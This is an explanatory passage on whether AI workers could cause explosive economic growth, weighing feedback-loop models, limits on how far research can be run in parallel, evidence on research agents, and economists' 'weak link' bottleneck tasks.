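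The philosopher Toby Ord argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity, as in Trammell and Korinek's case of automated production. Ord also stresses how long each pass through the feedback loop takes. A new program can be ready within days, but a new chip factory takes years, so a loop that depends on building factories could be slow even if the feedback is strong.

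### An answer to the lack of precedent

No large economy has ever grown by 30% a year. China averaged 9.5% between 1979 and 2018, and much of that came from adopting technology that other countries already had. Like Karnofsky, Davidson replies that growth rates have reached unprecedented levels before. GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

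The argument about AI workers provides a mechanism for faster growth, which a list of past increases cannot. Explosive growth would then come from restoring an old relation, in which more output led to more labour, with AI now supplying the labour. The objection that such growth is unprecedented still has some force, because reaching 30% a year by 2100 would require a tenfold increase in the growth rate, faster than any in history.

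In 2021, Davidson's main report put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 above 10%. This combined a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time with a chance of more than one third that it would then cause explosive growth. An appendix gave an overall figure of about 30%. The estimate of when AI would arrive is now the most out of date. Trammell and Korinek report that by 2025, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that AI able to do any intellectual task at human level would exist by 2033. If such AI were certain to arrive, Davidson's other estimate would put the chance of explosive growth above one third.

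### What pays for the computing power

The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Davidson and colleagues cite, which means it more than triples each year. Cheaper chips explain part of this growth. At the rate of price decline that Erdil and Besiroglu use, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year, so spending must still have multiplied by about two and a half each year. World output grows by about 3% a year, so a constant share of it could not have paid for this.

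In Davidson's equation, this is mainly a rise in s, the amount of AI labour bought per unit of output. For the feedback loop to work, output (Y) must also rise as AI workers produce more, and their earnings must pay for further AI workers. Computing figures don't measure how far this is happening, because a chip bought with borrowed money adds as much to the stock as one bought with AI revenue. Only revenue left over after running costs can pay for expansion without new outside money.

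Outside capital can start the process but cannot sustain this pace for long. The United States spent about $0.5 trillion on information-processing equipment in 2024, or 1.7% of its GDP. If that spending multiplied by 2.5 each year, it would exceed the country's whole 2024 GDP within five years. AI chips are only part of this equipment, so spending on them could grow at this rate for somewhat longer. Eventually, either computing investment must slow down or AI must raise output enough to pay for it. Trammell and Korinek found no sign of such a rise in output in American data up to 2025. Economic growth was not rising, and computing equipment was not rapidly becoming a larger part of the capital stock.

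## Would more copies produce more ideas and more output?

In Karnofsky's food example, 205 people have 205 ideas, and every idea raises output. The example assumes that people working at the same time have different ideas, and that the rest of the economy can put new ideas to use. Economists have questioned both assumptions for AI workers. By late 2026 there was also some evidence from AI agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step.

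### When two teams make the same discovery

A second identical factory doubles output, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because everyone can already use the first team's discovery. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell (2026) concludes that extra researchers speed up progress only if the research can be divided into different useful tasks and the results combined.

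The research equation already allows for some overlap. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the speed of progress. But the equation puts no upper limit on that speed, so a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. The factory will not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers join the staff, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably in several rounds.

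Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. The ceiling depends on "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods for dividing up research and combining the results. One example is the AI company Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on a single project. In the research equation, L becomes the number of researchers available or the ceiling, whichever is smaller.

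Trammell thinks that in the past, a shortage of researchers usually held progress back more than this ceiling did. Automation could reverse that. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run vastly more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today. We can infer little from past growth rates about how well so many could work together.

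The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises as technology improves. The table illustrates Trammell's three cases with invented numbers. λ is 1 and φ is 0, so each doubling of technology takes twice as much research as the one before. The number of AI researchers quadruples each time technology doubles. At the start, the ceiling is just high enough for all of them to be useful.

| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of technology | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Infinite technology |
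|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times (usual explosion) | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | After 2 years |
| 2.8 times (slower explosion) | 14 months | 10 | 7 | 5 | After 4 years |
| 2 times (no lasting acceleration) | 17 months | 17 | 17 | 17 | Never |

In the bottom row, the number of AI researchers grows enormously, but more and more of them have nothing useful to do. Growth could still be much faster than before automation. Trammell thinks automating research will probably cause an explosion anyway, but notes that economists have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises.

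### A hundred Jennifer Doudnas

Karnofsky imagined copies of Jennifer Doudna following up experiments that the original has no time for. The first few copies would probably be very useful. Larger numbers would be held up because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If a project needs ten experiments in sequence and each takes a month, it takes ten months with one Doudna or with a thousand, although a thousand could run many projects side by side. AI research has the same problem because training a model involves long chains of calculations. Faster chips complete each chain sooner, but more chips only allow more chains to run at once.

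The copies would also resemble one another. Suppose 100 Doudnas each pick one of 100 equally promising projects at random. On average they cover about 63 projects, and doubling their number raises this to only about 87. If they all prefer the same project and choose it, they cover only one. They could cover all 100 by agreeing on who does what.

Agreement among copies does not help them pursue a project that none of them thinks of. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He considers the similarity of today's AI copies a severe limitation because their biases are much more alike than those of a human team of the same size. Doudna did her prize-winning work with Emmanuelle Charpentier, a microbiologist with a different background.

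This objection is weaker against the Duplicator than against an AI company running one model. The Duplicator could copy thousands of different scientists, and their copies would become less alike as they worked on different things. Developers could also train copies of an AI model differently, and Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more diverse than human ones.

AI copies also have some advantages over human colleagues. A new copy starts with everything the original has learned, and all the copies can read the same code and experiment records. Trammell accepts that replacing human researchers with AI could therefore raise the ceiling a great deal at once. Further acceleration would still require the ceiling to keep rising.

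### Better researchers instead of more of them

AI researchers can become better as well as more numerous, and making them better avoids the problem of dividing the work. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts in research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. Researchers with better taste make more progress with the same computing power. In the study's recent data, this benefit doubled with every 4.6-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability.

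The researchers put this rate into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, in place of an earlier assumption of about 8 points per doubling. Better taste alone then produced ever-faster progress in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. The result assumes that the recent rate of improvement continues throughout the forecast.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a less optimistic conclusion about quality alone. In its model, lasting acceleration requires both running more AI researchers on the same computing power and making AI capable of more kinds of research task. If the number of AI researchers stays fixed, they cannot sustain even exponential growth as ideas get harder to find. If AI remains unable to do some necessary tasks, the humans who do them limit progress. The papers differ partly because better taste in *TasteVal* keeps making each experiment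 more valuable, whereas greater capability in this model only widens the range of tasks that AI can do.

Current gains appear too small for a self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that each extra point on the Epoch index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and it has been rising. This is a rough calculation from engineers' reported gains, and it omits improvement in choosing experiments, which *TasteVal* measures.

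### What AI agents have done in research

*Research acceleration* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures on its researchers' use of agents. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person and estimated how many its agents completed without human help, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
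|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

The success rate varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the rise may come from choosing tasks better.

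These figures bear mainly on whether AI can replace human researchers, which has to happen before the number of copies matters. They do not show how many new ideas the finished tasks produced, or whether twice as many agents would produce twice as many ideas. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth ten without, but it is an opinion about the agents' value, not a measure of research progress.

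Trammell proposes measuring the benefit of extra agents by giving groups of different sizes the same problem and the same amount of time, then seeing at what size additional agents mostly repeat one another's work. The problem could be speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that size can increase.

AI agents have done worse where success is harder to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers clearly rejected papers that leading agents wrote in a test of open-ended research. They call this a first result and plan to repeat the test with newer models. If the weakness persists, more copies would help most with well-defined problems, and people would still have to decide which problems are worth working on.

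### How one slow task limits output

New ideas may also fail to raise output much, because producing almost anything takes several tasks. Suppose a company installs heating systems, and each needs one design and one installation. Fifty designers and fifty installers complete 100 systems a year. If AI then provides unlimited free designs, the company still completes 100 systems, because the installers cannot work any faster. If all the designers retrain as installers, it completes 200, and better design software cannot raise that number further.

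Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They found that tasks AI cannot do may hold back growth even when AI does most other tasks, but that growth could still explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the slow tasks weak links and estimate how much they matter. Their results depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution, or how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is 0, as in the heating example, extra designs are useless without extra installations. If σ is 1, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another. Davidson and colleagues use the Cobb-Douglas formula, which sets σ to 1, in their 2026 model.

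Suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, accounts for about a third.

| What AI does without limit | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
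|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.7% more output | 2% | 6% | No limit |
| All cognitive work | 14% more output | 50% | 238% | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive work raises output by just under a fifth. In the 2026 model, a million times as many AI workers on 5% of tasks would double output. With σ at 0.3, even infinitely many would add only about 2%.

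The small gains depend partly on assuming that nothing else changes. If AI did all cognitive work, the people who do it now could move to other jobs. If they and their equipment were as productive there as the people and equipment already in those jobs, output would rise by almost 80% instead of a fifth. That would still be a one-time increase, and many office workers would need long training to become good electricians or nurses.

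The Duplicator itself avoids most of this problem, because copied people can wire houses and care for patients. It comes from replacing copied people with AI workers that cannot yet do everything people can. Karnofsky's digital people would also face it until they had good enough robots.

### How fast could the weak links disappear?

Jones and Tonetti attribute past growth mainly to machines taking over more tasks. Machines in American private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kind of work. But if machines had done only the tasks they already did in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

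The weakest part of this account is the history of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum estimate of the machines' lead falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They then simulate the future with a feedback loop in which automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the pace of the whole private economy, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth reaches almost 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060.

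Even in the fast scenario, growth does not explode if people must always do some essential tasks. Suppose people must always do 5% of tasks and machines do the rest without limit. Output rises to about 3.6 times its original level, and growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at their tasks. Jones and Tonetti set that rate at 0.5% a year.

Davidson replies that sufficiently advanced AI may learn to do the slow tasks too, or find ways to produce things without them. In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor makes a similar objection to Jones and Tonetti and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come sooner than they assume. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the wider disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes weak links.

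In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth explodes once machines have taken over the last weak links, which is consistent with Davidson's reply. The dispute is therefore largely about whether any essential tasks will stay human and how long the others will take to automate. Past automation offers limited guidance, because earlier machines lacked a general ability to learn new jobs. But finding ways around a task also takes ideas and time, so AI cannot avoid every delay by producing more of what it already does well.

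An essential task that stays slow can limit how many ideas the extra copies produce, as well as how much those ideas raise output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones observes that computers can do calculations extremely fast, but people still decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. In Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), AI's effect on any field of research depends on how many of the tasks it can do, how well it does them and how much the remaining tasks slow the work.

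### The pace of people and organisations

Kapoor and colleagues argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly AI changes society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but existing companies and professions have to adopt its new abilities, within existing laws. In medicine, for example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They do not treat such delays as permanent, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators could change their procedures.

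Their argument concerns the step from ideas to output, and it is a better reason to expect a slow start than a permanent limit. Karnofsky forecasts that output could double every year or month, which would require institutions to adapt at a similar speed. Companies staffed mostly by AI might adapt faster than existing ones, but they would still need permits, customers and access to land.
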